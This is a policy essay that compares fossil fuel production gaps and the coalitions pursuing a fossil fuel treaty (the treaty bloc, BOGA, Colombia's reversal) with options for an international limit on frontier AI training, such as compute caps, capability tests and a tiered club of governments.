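In the 2025 edition, governments' planned fossil fuel production for 2030 exceeds the 1.5°C pathway by 120% and the 2°C pathway by 77%, according to IISD's *Governments’ Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025). If the 1.5°C pathway allows 100 units, governments plan 220, and the 2°C pathway allows about 124 (220 ÷ 1.77). The weaker target therefore allows roughly a quarter more production that year.

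The total does not show the large differences between fuels. The table combines figures from the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025) with the 2°C figures for each fuel in the Mail & Guardian.

| Fuel | Gap in 2030 for 1.5°C | Gap in 2030 for 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 500% | 330% |
| Oil | 31% | 16% |
| Gas | 92% | 33% |
| All fossil fuels | 120% | 77% |

Governments plan to produce six times as much coal as the 1.5°C pathway allows, but their planned oil production exceeds the pathway by less than a third. Their plans in 2023 exceeded it by 110% across all fossil fuels. That gap has since grown, partly because they now plan to produce 7% more coal and 5% more gas in 2030 than they did in 2023.

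Planned production in 2030 is also 35% above what countries' own climate pledges imply. If every country kept its pledge, production would still be about 163 units on the same scale, far above the 1.5°C level of 100.

### Plans are not output

The word "plan" covers very different documents. China publishes no official production forecasts, so in 2023 the researchers used scenarios from the research arms of two state oil companies. For Saudi oil, they averaged two scenarios from an investor prospectus from Aramco, the national oil company. They assumed that oil production in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates would grow in line with planned capacity, although oil exporters often leave some capacity idle. The American figures are a government forecast of production by mostly private companies.

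Events can also make plans outdated. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4% in 2026 because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. The Production Gap Report itself notes that the plans conflict with expectations that demand for all three fuels will peak before 2030. If those expectations are right, producers will be unable to sell some of the planned fuel.

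The gap is therefore a poor forecast of production but a useful warning about investment. Companies build mines and wells based on such plans, and as Green and Denniss argued, owners tend to keep a mine running once they have paid for it.

### A benchmark that moves

The consistent level is also uncertain, because the modelled pathways assume that people will capture carbon dioxide from power stations and factories or remove it from the air. IISD (2023) warned that these methods might not develop at the necessary scale, and that countries would then have to phase out fossil fuels faster. If a shortfall in these methods lowered the consistent level from 100 units to 90, the same plans would exceed it by 144%.

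In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the world had lost the chance to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that even in UNEP's new "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before declining with the help of carbon removal. UNEP's emissions gap compares climate pledges with a safe level of emissions. The most ambitious version of the pledges leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035 against the new scenario. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the old scenario, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The change of scenario therefore narrowed the gap by 9 billion tonnes without any cut in emissions.

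The next Production Gap Report will have a similar problem, because its 1.5°C pathways also assume little or no overshoot. Climate Analytics, one of the report's partners, has already calculated a newer pathway in *Halve fossil fuels within a decade to avoid catastrophic climate damage* (2026). In this pathway, the world halves its fossil fuel use by 2035 and ends it by 2070 at the latest, to bring warming below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

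### Counting the carbon in mines and fields

The production gap covers what countries plan to produce, but it doesn't show which mines and fields the fuel will come from. Newell and Simms wanted governments to start with a public count of reserves, and two non-profits launched one in 2022, called the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels. Carbon Tracker, a London think tank, built it with data from Global Energy Monitor. The registry combines government and company data on more than 50,000 fields in 89 countries, which account for 75% of world production, and calculates the emissions the fuel would cause.

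The Treaty Initiative wants to use the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels to monitor a future treaty, according to the initiative's website. According to a development version of its own site, the registry is an initiative of the treaty campaign and takes no position on policy. A producer that opposed the treaty might doubt this neutrality, though the data and the emissions model are open for anyone to check.

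At the launch, Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* put the emissions from the world's fossil fuel reserves at more than 3.5 trillion tonnes. This was over seven times the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, the amount of carbon dioxide people could still emit before warming was likely to pass that limit.

Oil Change International (2026), a campaign group, counts only fields and mines that companies have already developed. Extracting and burning all the fuel in them would release 897 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C is about 130 billion tonnes, or three years of current emissions, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. Developed sites alone therefore hold almost seven times the budget, which in 2022 was the ratio for all reserves. Much of the change is due to the budget shrinking as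 people kept emitting and scientists revised their estimates. Oil Change International (2023) had already named the shrinking budget as the main reason its results changed.

These figures show the limits of a ban on new extraction. IISD's *Existing oil, gas and coal extraction sites need to be closed down* describes an earlier study in *Environmental Research Letters*, which found that keeping to 1.5°C would require companies to close some existing sites early. This is compatible with the IEA's finding that a 1.5°C world needs no new fields, because falling demand would leave some of the fuel in existing sites unused.

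### What outsiders can see of AI's growth

An AI version of the Production Gap Report would also start by collecting plans, and several organisations already gather some of the data. Epoch AI, a research institute, is the most thorough. It estimates the compute used to train well-known models and tracks the chips and data centres they depend on.

Epoch estimates chip sales from companies' financial reports and analysts' figures. By early 2026 it put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. It measures large data centres using satellite images and building permits, and works out a site's power from its cooling equipment. Its first list, in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The IEA estimates that all data centres, including those running ordinary websites and company databases as well as AI, used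 about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and projects about 945 for 2030.

Investment is easier to track, because listed companies tell shareholders how much they expect to spend. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast between $175 billion and $185 billion. These sums are only a rough guide to AI spending, since Amazon's also includes warehouses.

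For AI, the closest equivalent to a government's fossil fuel production plan is the capacity that companies announce, and it's at least as unreliable. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. Four months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but a forecast for 2030 based on the first would have needed revising. Adding up announcements can also count the same site twice, because the company that builds it and the company that rents it may both announce it.

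Training runs are the hardest part to observe. Epoch found that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimated about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Such estimates often depend on indirect evidence because companies stopped publishing training details. OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

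Companies also seldom disclose how they divide their chips between training, research and serving customers. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. A tracker of released models would miss most of this activity. Military projects are presumably even harder to count.

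Governments usually have an oil production forecast, even if it's a bad one. AI companies don't publish schedules of the training runs they plan for the next five years, and they may not have them. A treaty could provide this information, because MIRI's draft would require developers to report medium-sized runs in advance.

### An illustrative compute gap

Until companies publish such plans, the only possible substitute is a projection. In 2024 Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, after studying whether companies could obtain enough power, chips and data. MIRI's proposed limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The production gap formula then gives:

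(2 × 10<sup>29</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup>) − 1 = 199,999

This is a gap of almost 20 million percent. It is only an illustration, because Epoch was projecting what would be possible and no government has accepted MIRI's limit. The table shows how the ratio changes with the limit. The European Union and the Biden administration used the two higher figures as thresholds for regulation or reporting, not as caps.

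| Hypothetical cap | Grok 4 in 2025 (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) | Projected run in 2030 (2 × 10<sup>29</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI) | 500 times the cap | 200,000 times the cap |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU threshold) | 50 times the cap | 20,000 times the cap |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Biden threshold) | 5 times the cap | 2,000 times the cap |

Replacing the 1.5°C target with 2°C lowers the ratio of planned fossil fuel production to the limit only from 2.2 to 1.77. The equivalent ratio for AI varies a hundredfold depending on the cap, so critics could reasonably say that it mostly reflects the opinion of whoever chose the cap.

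The comparison has another flaw. The production gap adds up all the fuel in the world, because the climate responds to the total. MIRI's limit applies to each training run separately, so it would make more sense to count those that exceed it than to measure the largest. An annual count of new runs above the limit would be easy to understand and would not need a forecast for 2030, although it would miss secret runs.

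Adding up the world's computing power would be less useful, because the total does not measure how close the world is to a forbidden run. Fifteen million H100s could together perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a minute at the speed MIRI assumes, but many of those chips serve ordinary users.

### Why compute has no carbon budget

Climate scientists can calculate a budget because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. At that rate, the 897 billion tonnes in developed fields and mines would add about 0.4°C. It makes little difference which country burns the fuel or in which decade.

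The budget still depends on political judgments that 1.5°C is the right limit and that an even chance of meeting it is good enough. But once governments have chosen a temperature and a probability, scientists can convert them into tonnes, and people who disagree about politics can check the calculation.

Nobody can make the same conversion for AI. Governments could agree to accept no more than a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system, but no equation would convert that into a compute limit in FLOP. Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and the danger also depends on the model's goals, its safeguards and who has access to it. Risk may not rise smoothly with compute either. A slightly larger model could acquire a dangerous skill that the previous one lacked, or a much larger one could turn out to be harmless.

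The Production Gap Report also gains authority because governments agreed in Paris to pursue the 1.5°C limit, so the researchers can compare governments' plans with their own promise. An AI report based on MIRI's limit would compare companies' plans with a number that neither the companies nor their governments have accepted.

### Choosing a limit without a budget

An AI agreement would need a substitute for the carbon budget. The simplest is a fixed cap on compute, which a regulator can apply before training starts and a researcher can use directly in the gap formula. But the number is arbitrary, and the cap becomes more permissive as algorithms improve.

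Capability tests measure something closer to the harm. METR, for example, measures how long software tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has since found faster growth. Governments could set a limit on task length, and the gap between planned growth and the limit would then be a period of time. At the slower rate, models would go from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month in about two and a half years. A minister might find that more useful than a gap of 20 million percent.

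However, there is no agreement on how long a task a model must be able to complete before it counts as dangerous, and skill at ordinary programming is only indirect evidence of danger. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is more relevant but harder to publish in detail, because the questions could help a terrorist.

A panel of experts could weigh evidence that neither a cap nor a test captures, such as a new training method or a near miss. The UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it assesses evidence and does not set limits. Expert advice has a more direct role in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its expert panels report at least every four years, and governments can then tighten the existing cuts without negotiating a new treaty. Those experts can estimate how much ozone a tonne of each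 chemical destroys. AI experts disagree about whether the danger is serious, so a panel's limit could depend heavily on who sat on it.

An agreement to halt training would probably need a cap, because a regulator has to decide before the model exists. Tests and expert judgement could then help revise the cap, much as MIRI's draft proposes. But the cap would still be a negotiated judgement, and a government with a promising model to train could dispute it more easily than it could dispute carbon calculations.

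## Recruiting the first governments

A limit has no force until some governments accept it, and the first ones have to commit without knowing who will follow. Two groups have tried to recruit these first governments to limit fossil fuels. The treaty bloc consists of governments that have joined the effort to develop the fossil fuel treaty. It is open to any state that supports the proposal and imposes no duties yet. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA) sets conditions, and its full members must stop issuing new oil and gas licences.

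### Thirty governments in four years

At the UN General Assembly in September 2022, Vanuatu became the first state to call for the treaty. Tuvalu followed on 8 November, during that year's UN climate talks, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Press Releases*. The table shows how the bloc grew after that.

| Date | Total | New members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 2 | Vanuatu, Tuvalu |
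| September 2023 | 8 | Fiji, Niue, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Antigua and Barbuda, Timor-Leste |
| December 2023 | 12 | Palau, Colombia, Samoa, Nauru |
| September 2024 | 14 | Marshall Islands, Micronesia |
| Late 2024 | 16 | Bahamas, Pakistan |
| June 2025 | 17 | Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| November 2025 | 18 | Cambodia |
| November 2026 | 30 | Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya, Nepal, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and others |

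Down To Earth's *COP30* (2025) reported that Cambodia joined at COP30, the 2025 climate talks in Brazil. The total was still 18 in late April 2026, so the last twelve joined in less than seven months.

The figure of 30 comes from the Initiative and is hard to check. The six new members in the table are those that Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, named in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*. With the earlier 18, they make 24, and the agency did not name the other six. It also wrote that the countries had signed the treaty, but there is no text to sign.

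Colombia's position is unclear too. It was the bloc's largest fossil fuel producer, but Gustavo Petro, the president who brought it into the bloc, left office in August 2026. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports that the country has withdrawn from a related coalition it helped found. If Colombia has also left the treaty bloc, the remaining producers are mostly small, such as Ghana, Pakistan and Timor-Leste.

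Countries can join the campaign without fully endorsing the treaty. The Guardian's *Pakistan and Bahamas join push for global pact* reported that the Bahamas was the 15th country to endorse it fully, while Pakistan was only engaging with the proposal. The Initiative counted both as members, and has since tended to describe members as "participating in discussions".

Governments can also attend as observers before deciding whether to join. Ten did so at a meeting in April 2026, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026), and at least four of them (Ghana, Kenya, Nepal and Panama) were members by November. A Ghanaian official said at the meeting that his country would need approval from its cabinet and then its parliament. In early November, Ghana's foreign minister was still saying that the proposed treaty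 "deserved serious consideration", according to The Voice St. Lucia's *Fossil Fuel Treaty Proposal Gains Momentum as Commonwealth Ministers Consider Just Transition* (2026). Two weeks later Ghana was included in the count of 30, so the total is a better measure of interest than of commitment.

### Islands, cities and Nobel laureates

Eleven of the first 18 members are Pacific island states and three are in the Caribbean. These countries are badly exposed to climate change, and most produce no fossil fuels. They also negotiate together in regional bodies, so a minister from Vanuatu can put the proposal to a dozen neighbours at one meeting. The Initiative often holds meetings alongside gatherings that these governments would attend anyway. The twelve states that had endorsed the treaty by the end of 2023 arranged to meet separately at a UN conference for small islands in Antigua and Barbuda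 in May 2024. The Initiative returned to Antigua and Barbuda in November 2026 to brief Commonwealth ministers.

In April 2026, Pacific ministers issued a declaration called the Tassiriki Call. According to Scoop's *Pacific Nations Launch Landmark Declaration For A Fossil Fuel Free Pacific*, it commits them to a joint diplomatic strategy for promoting the treaty in every regional and international forum.

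The Initiative started with supporters who could not sign a treaty. By September 2021, a year before the first state joined, 101 Nobel laureates, 14 cities and regional governments and more than 700 organisations had backed it, according to Common Dreams' *2180 scientists worldwide demand fossil fuel non proliferation treaty* (2021). The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Progress* now lists 201 cities and regional governments and more than 4,380 organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's support lets a minister present the treaty as a measure against air pollution as well as climate change.

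The campaign compares its cities to the nuclear-free cities that helped build support for a treaty against nuclear weapons. A mayor can't refuse an offshore drilling licence, but a council vote makes local news and gives campaigners an ally who can lobby ministers. So far, there is little sign that local and state endorsements lead national governments to join. Vancouver endorsed the treaty in 2020 and California did in 2023, but neither Canada nor the United States has joined.

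The European Parliament called for a fossil fuel treaty in 2022 and again before the 2023 climate talks, but no EU government is in the bloc seeking one. The bloc's 30 members are all from the Global South, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty website. Spain has come closest to joining, as one of the observers in April.

The Initiative's plan has five phases:

1. Build a public campaign and publish research.
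2. Recruit a first group of governments and UN agencies, and win support in regional bodies such as the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean Community.
3. Obtain a formal mandate to negotiate, inside or outside the UN.
4. Negotiate for 12 to 24 months, then ratify the treaty.
5. Monitor the treaty and bring in more countries.

Six years after its launch, the Initiative is still in the second phase. It hopes the bloc can make progress towards a mandate at a conference in July 2027, the second in the series that began in Santa Marta. If governments agreed on a mandate there and opened talks at once, the plan implies a finished text between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

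### What BOGA asks of its members

Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA) at the Glasgow climate talks in November 2021. The other founding core members were France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden and Wales. Only governments that decide on oil and gas licences can join, which excludes nearly all cities but admits some states, provinces and self-governing territories.

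The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Our Members* describes three tiers. Core members promise to hold no more oil and gas licensing rounds and to set a date, consistent with the Paris Agreement, for ending existing production. Associate members take at least one smaller step, such as banning fracking, reforming producer subsidies, or ending public finance for oil and gas projects abroad. Friends support the alliance's declaration and say they are working towards such measures.

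The associate tier is easy to join because a government can qualify by "signalling an interest" in making commitments later. The alliance wanted those commitments before 2025, and its website still lists the expired date.

Portugal and Washington State later became core members, and Spain, Kenya and Samoa joined the alliance in 2023. New Zealand, a founding associate, left in 2025, the same year it repealed its ban on new offshore exploration. The alliance could not prevent this because members make only a political promise and can withdraw without penalty. Quebec has replaced Costa Rica as co-chair.

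The core members produce very little oil and gas. Denmark, the largest producer among the founders, pumped about 65,000 barrels of oil a day in 2021, less than 0.1% of the world's output. Its share of the world's gas was even smaller. Costa Rica has never produced oil commercially. California, which joined as an associate, produced more than five times as much oil as Denmark.

BOGA also has a fund that pays for planning. It started with about $10 million from philanthropic foundations, which is too little to replace a producer's income. Iraq earned roughly that much from oil exports every hour in 2024. On 20 November 2026 the alliance announced a programme for Iraq, run jointly with the NDC Partnership, a group that helps countries carry out their climate pledges. Iraq will prepare a plan to diversify its economy and support workers. Kazakhstan, Chad, and Trinidad and Tobago already had similar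 programmes, according to the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Iraq establishes BOGA-NDC Partnership programme* (2026).

Iraq did not promise in the announcement to produce less oil. But it produces more than 4 million barrels a day, over sixty times as much as Denmark did in 2021, and it is now discussing a future without oil with an alliance that wants to end production. The fund gives BOGA a working relationship with a large producer that is far from ready to join.

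### What each method gained

The treaty bloc has grown faster than BOGA, as one would expect of a group that asks less of its members. It also recruited Colombia, which was pumping about 750,000 barrels of oil a day and exporting large amounts of coal when it joined, far more than any core member of BOGA. A producer that would not meet BOGA's conditions for core membership can still join a discussion about a treaty that might pay it to stop producing.

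The bloc's main weakness is a lack of money. Its members want a just transition fund and debt relief, and Ghana's foreign minister asked for cheap loans, debt restructuring and technology. Most of the governments that could pay for this are outside the bloc. At COP31, the climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, the EU's climate commissioner called any conversation about new money "dead in the water", according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign. Several BOGA members are rich, but their alliance has raised only small sums.

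The bloc's best result so far is the attention it has drawn. In December 2024 its ministers proposed a series of conferences on ending fossil fuels, and 57 countries, more than three times the bloc's membership at the time, attended the first in Santa Marta in April 2026. Alex Rafalowicz, the Initiative's director, told the International Bar Association that the conference "really did break the dam". He is not a neutral judge, but the small bloc did get many larger countries to discuss a subject that the UN talks had mostly avoided.

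Members have also used the main UN talks to make their case. Panama's environment minister told a press conference at COP31 that an oil mafia was holding the world hostage. *Tensions Flare Over Fossil Fuels at UN Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that Panama would rather have left those talks without an agreement than accept a bad one. The final text still did not mention fossil fuels.

It is harder to say whether either group has kept any fuel in the ground. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation comparing their effects, and most of the available figures come from the groups themselves. BOGA's tiers at least show what a core member has promised. But Denmark had already made both core promises in 2020, a year before the alliance existed, so its membership doesn't show that BOGA changed Danish policy.

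The two methods can work together. Kenya and Samoa belong to both groups, and a government could join the bloc first and accept BOGA's conditions later. But BOGA has few large producers and the bloc has few rich governments, so neither has much to offer a country that depends on oil.

### Governments that have backed limits on AI

No national government seems to have endorsed a halt to frontier training by early December 2026. Governments have agreed to several limits on AI, but nearly all of them concern particular uses:

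- The EU's AI Act has banned some uses since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour.
- In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In December 2024, 166 countries voted at the UN for further talks on autonomous weapons, and more than 120 have supported negotiating a treaty on them.

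A statement from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul came closer to limiting the models themselves. The 27 countries that signed it, including the United States, Britain and Kenya, agreed to work on identifying the level at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They did not promise to stop at that level, and China did not sign.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses that are never acceptable. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of government, but no government did. With less than a month left, there is no sign of an agreement.

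Individual lawmakers have gone further, including Sanders and Casar in the United States and the more than 150 whom Miotti counts in Britain and Canada. But no national parliament appears to have voted for a halt. The European Parliament voted twice for a fossil fuel treaty, and neither vote led any government to join, so support from individual lawmakers is weak evidence of what Britain or Canada will do.

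The AI campaigns of late 2026 therefore look much like the Treaty Initiative in 2021, with support from many laureates and organisations but no states. The Initiative recruited its first state two years after its launch. AI campaigners have some advantages that it lacked, including a complete draft treaty from MIRI and a bill in Congress.

### Which countries might go first

Countries that face harm from AI but have no frontier developer would give up the least by joining. They are the closest match to Vanuatu, but the resemblance is limited. Rising seas threaten Pacific islands more than most places, which gives their ministers a special claim to be heard. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger every country, so no small state could speak as the obvious victim.

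Some countries are unusually exposed to lesser harms from AI. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of which AI could do. But a halt to training new AI models would only partly protect their jobs, as with truck drivers in the United States.

Costa Rica may be a better candidate. In 2022 it declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers, so its officials know what a cyberattack can do to a small state. The country has no army and co-founded BOGA, and a Costa Rican diplomat presided over the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2023 it hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of this shows that its current government wants to limit frontier training, but its diplomats have the experience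 and regional contacts to start a bloc.

Kenya also has a suitable record, since it belongs to both fossil fuel groups and was a signatory in Seoul. It would probably want something in return. Ghana expects finance from a fossil fuel treaty, and poorer countries could likewise ask for guaranteed access to existing AI models before supporting a ban on new ones.

A bloc of 30 such states would hold about 15% of the votes in the UN General Assembly and could put the subject on the agenda, but it would have almost no effect on which AI models are trained or who trains them.

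The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could have a large effect on AI development through their control of chip supplies. When Denmark stopped licensing new oil fields, other producers could easily make up the difference, but no other company could soon replace ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. These countries host few of the leading AI developers, so they might like a say in how others develop AI. But each earns a great deal from the AI boom, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. They are unlikely to defy an American president who opposes international control of AI, so they will probably wait for Washington or move as a group.

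The countries that host leading AI companies have the most direct power over frontier AI and the most to lose from limiting it. The United States and China each have a strong reason not to go first. Britain is in a similar but milder position. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British government has its own institute for testing frontier models. If Britain alone banned large training runs, Google could do them in the United States.

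An AI campaign could also recruit regional governments, as BOGA does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, which in 2025 passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans. The American constitution forbids states to make treaties, but California could join a political coalition, as it did with BOGA. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so even a modest promise could lead to a lawsuit.

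### A club for AI with three tiers

BOGA's tiers could be adapted for governments that want to limit frontier training, as in the following sketch.

| Tier | BOGA's requirement | Possible requirement for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core | End new licensing and set a date for ending production | Prohibit training above an agreed limit and open large clusters to inspection |
| Associate | Take at least one partial measure | Require notice of large training runs, sell chips only to monitored data centres, or keep public money and supercomputers out of runs above the limit |
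| Friend | Support the declaration and work towards measures | Support the limit, promise not to host training above it, and set a date for the first national law |

The core tier needs no date for ending existing AI, because the aim is to keep today's models in use. A country like Costa Rica would give up nothing by joining it, while the United States would give up a great deal. BOGA has the same problem, and its number of core members is a poor measure of how much oil they control. An AI club could avoid misleading people by publishing its members' share of the world's AI chips next to the number of members. The share would be tiny at first, so campaigners would have good reason to dislike the idea, but it would help everyone else judge how much the club covers.

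The associate tier would suit the chip suppliers and perhaps Britain. It should require a measure already in force, not just an interest in adopting one. The club could also move a government down a tier for repealing its measure, which would make a reversal like New Zealand's visible even if the country didn't leave.

The promise not to host forbidden training matters for friends because a country with cheap electricity and no AI company of its own could otherwise attract developers who wanted to escape a limit at home. Making the promise would mean giving up that possible investment, which a declaration alone does not require.

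Governments that host leading AI companies would need a different kind of promise. The core commitments of the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA) apply whatever other countries do. An AI club could let a government pass its law now but bring the ban into force only when members controlled, say, two-thirds of the world's AI chips. The Montreal Protocol used a similar rule and took effect only after at least 11 governments, representing two-thirds of the world's use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, had ratified it. Such a rule would let a government join early without putting its companies at a disadvantage, but training would continue as usual until the United States joined, because members could hardly reach two-thirds of the chips without it.

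A fund modelled on BOGA's could begin before any of this. It could help a government that isn't ready to join to count the large clusters on its territory, draft a licensing law or plan for slower growth in data centres. Malaysia might be interested, since it has attracted a lot of data centre construction and would lose some of it under a halt. As in Iraq, accepting help would not commit the government to a limit. It would give officials the data and staff they would need to adopt one later.

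## Telling endorsement from restraint

A campaign can gain members without changing how much anyone produces. The countries at the Santa Marta conference in April 2026 pump about a fifth of the world's oil, but *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks* (Parolin, 2026) reports that they made no new commitments there to phase out oil and gas. A government's commitment is easier to judge when we know what the government has given up and how easily a successor could reclaim it.

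### A test of cost

Four conditions separate a costly commitment from a free one:

- Output: the government can refuse production that would otherwise go ahead.
- Income: refusing it costs the country money.
- Legal force: ministers can't drop the commitment by themselves, because changing it takes a vote in parliament or the consent of other parties or countries.
- Survival: the commitment has outlasted the government that made it.

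A loss of income does not show restraint unless it comes with a limit on output. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government restricted sales of one of the company's chips to China. But the controls restrained only a rival, and American companies could still train models of any size at home.

Opposition at home is a useful clue that a commitment requires sacrifice, because people rarely protest against a promise that takes nothing from them. Newsday (2026) reported that members of a mining union protested outside the Santa Marta conference with signs that included "More oil, less Petro".

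### Colombia's halt and reversal

Colombia is the largest producer to have tried restraint. After Gustavo Petro became president in August 2022, his government stopped awarding contracts to explore for oil and gas, though oil and coal brought in about half of the country's export income. Petro announced support for the treaty only in December 2023, at an event with Vanuatu and Tuvalu (MinAmbiente, *Colombia leads Latin America in the call for the non-proliferation*, 2023). According to Bloomberg News' *How Coal Giant Colombia Is Trying to Wean Its Economy*, the country hoped to escape an economic trap as the world gave up the dirtiest fuels.

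Colombia's policy was narrower than the ban on all new exploration described in Changemakr's *Santa Marta coalition tested as co-chair Colombia turns back to fossil fuels*, because companies could keep exploring and drilling under more than 300 contracts they already held. A new licence takes nearly 20 years on average to produce oil, so Colombia was mostly giving up income from the 2040s.

The policy was also legally weak, because Petro's government had only stopped offering contracts and Congress never turned the halt into legislation. In July 2026 ministers were still preparing a bill to ban fracking, which they planned to file less than three weeks before leaving office, according to El País' *Gobierno radicará proyecto de ley para prohibir el fracking en Colombia* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, which assesses countries' climate policies, included the halt only in the lower of its projections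 for Colombia's emissions.

Abelardo de la Espriella won the presidential election in June 2026 and took office on 7 August. ABC News' *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (2026) reported his promise to revive the industry. Seven weeks later he announced that the government would fully reopen exploration and sign new contracts, including for fracking.

MercoPress's *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026) points out that the speech changed no rules. To restart fracking, the government would have to reverse the cancellation of earlier pilot projects and deal with restrictions from regulators and courts. Conventional exploration seems to need little more than a decision to offer contracts again.

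AsiaOne (2026) reported that the new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, blames Petro's restrictions on gas development for shortages that pushed some industries to dirtier fuels. The halt on new contracts can explain little of the shortages, since a contract signed in 2022 would probably not have produced gas by 2026. The same delay means that Petro's successor could restart exploration before the country had felt most of the harm from the halt.

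Ireland's government confirmed in November that Colombia had left the Santa Marta coalition. No one seems to have announced that Colombia left the treaty bloc too, and Anadolu Ajansı did not mention a departure when it reported that the bloc had reached 30 members. Colombia may therefore still belong to it. The bloc imposes no duties, so Colombia could sign drilling contracts as a member without breaking a promise to the others.

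Irene Vélez-Torres, Petro's last environment minister, said after the election that her government's work "cannot be erased" (Carbon Brief, *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world’s fossil-fuel transition*, 2026). By November she was accusing the new government of reversing protection of the Amazon as well (Democracy Now!, *Ecocide*, 2026).

Some things did last. Michigan Public (2025) reported that solar power grew from roughly 1.5% of Colombia's generating capacity in 2022 to around 9% in 2024. A new president has little reason to tear down solar farms. The conferences also continue. The Dutch climate minister told Carbon Brief that two new countries would host each year, with support from permanent organisations, because governments lose elections. This rotation protects the meetings, but a new government can still reverse its own country's policies.

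### Denmark, New Zealand and Tuvalu

Denmark's commitment is smaller but has lasted longer. Abnett and Nasralla report in *'Beyond Oil' Alliance Lands Members, but No Support from Large Oil Producers* that the country cancelled all future oil and gas licensing rounds in December 2020 and promised to end existing production by 2050. The energy ministry estimated the cost at 13 billion kroner, about $2 billion, or a little over half a percent of one year's GDP.

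Denmark gave up little in the short term by cancelling its licensing round. The French company Total had already withdrawn, leaving a single applicant. Companies could also keep working existing fields, and Danish gas production rose after the Tyra field reopened in 2024.

In 2018 New Zealand's parliament passed a law ending new permits for offshore exploration, but it left existing permits in force and allowed new ones onshore in Taranaki, the main producing region. Officials estimated that the government would lose about NZ$7.9 billion in revenue between 2027 and 2050, though their range of estimates was very wide. The National Party, which had opposed the ban from the start, won the 2023 election and repealed the ban with its allies in July 2025, by 68 votes to 54. New Zealand First, a small party in both governing coalitions, supported the ban in 2018 and the repeal in 2025.

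Tuvalu produces no fossil fuels, so it gives up no output or income by supporting the treaty. Its support also survived a change of government. Kausea Natano, the prime minister who endorsed the treaty in 2022, lost office after the 2024 election, and his successor's government will co-host the 2027 conference.

| Country | Oil output | Income given up | Legal force | After a change of government |
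|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | About 750,000 barrels a day | Potentially large, mostly after 2040 | Government decision | Reopening announced within two months |
| Denmark | About 65,000 barrels a day in 2021 | About $2 billion | Agreement between parties with a large majority | Still in place after the 2022 change of coalition |
| New Zealand | About 25,000 barrels a day in 2018 | About NZ$7.9 billion | Act of parliament | Repealed in 2025 |
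| Tuvalu | None | None | None | Unchanged |

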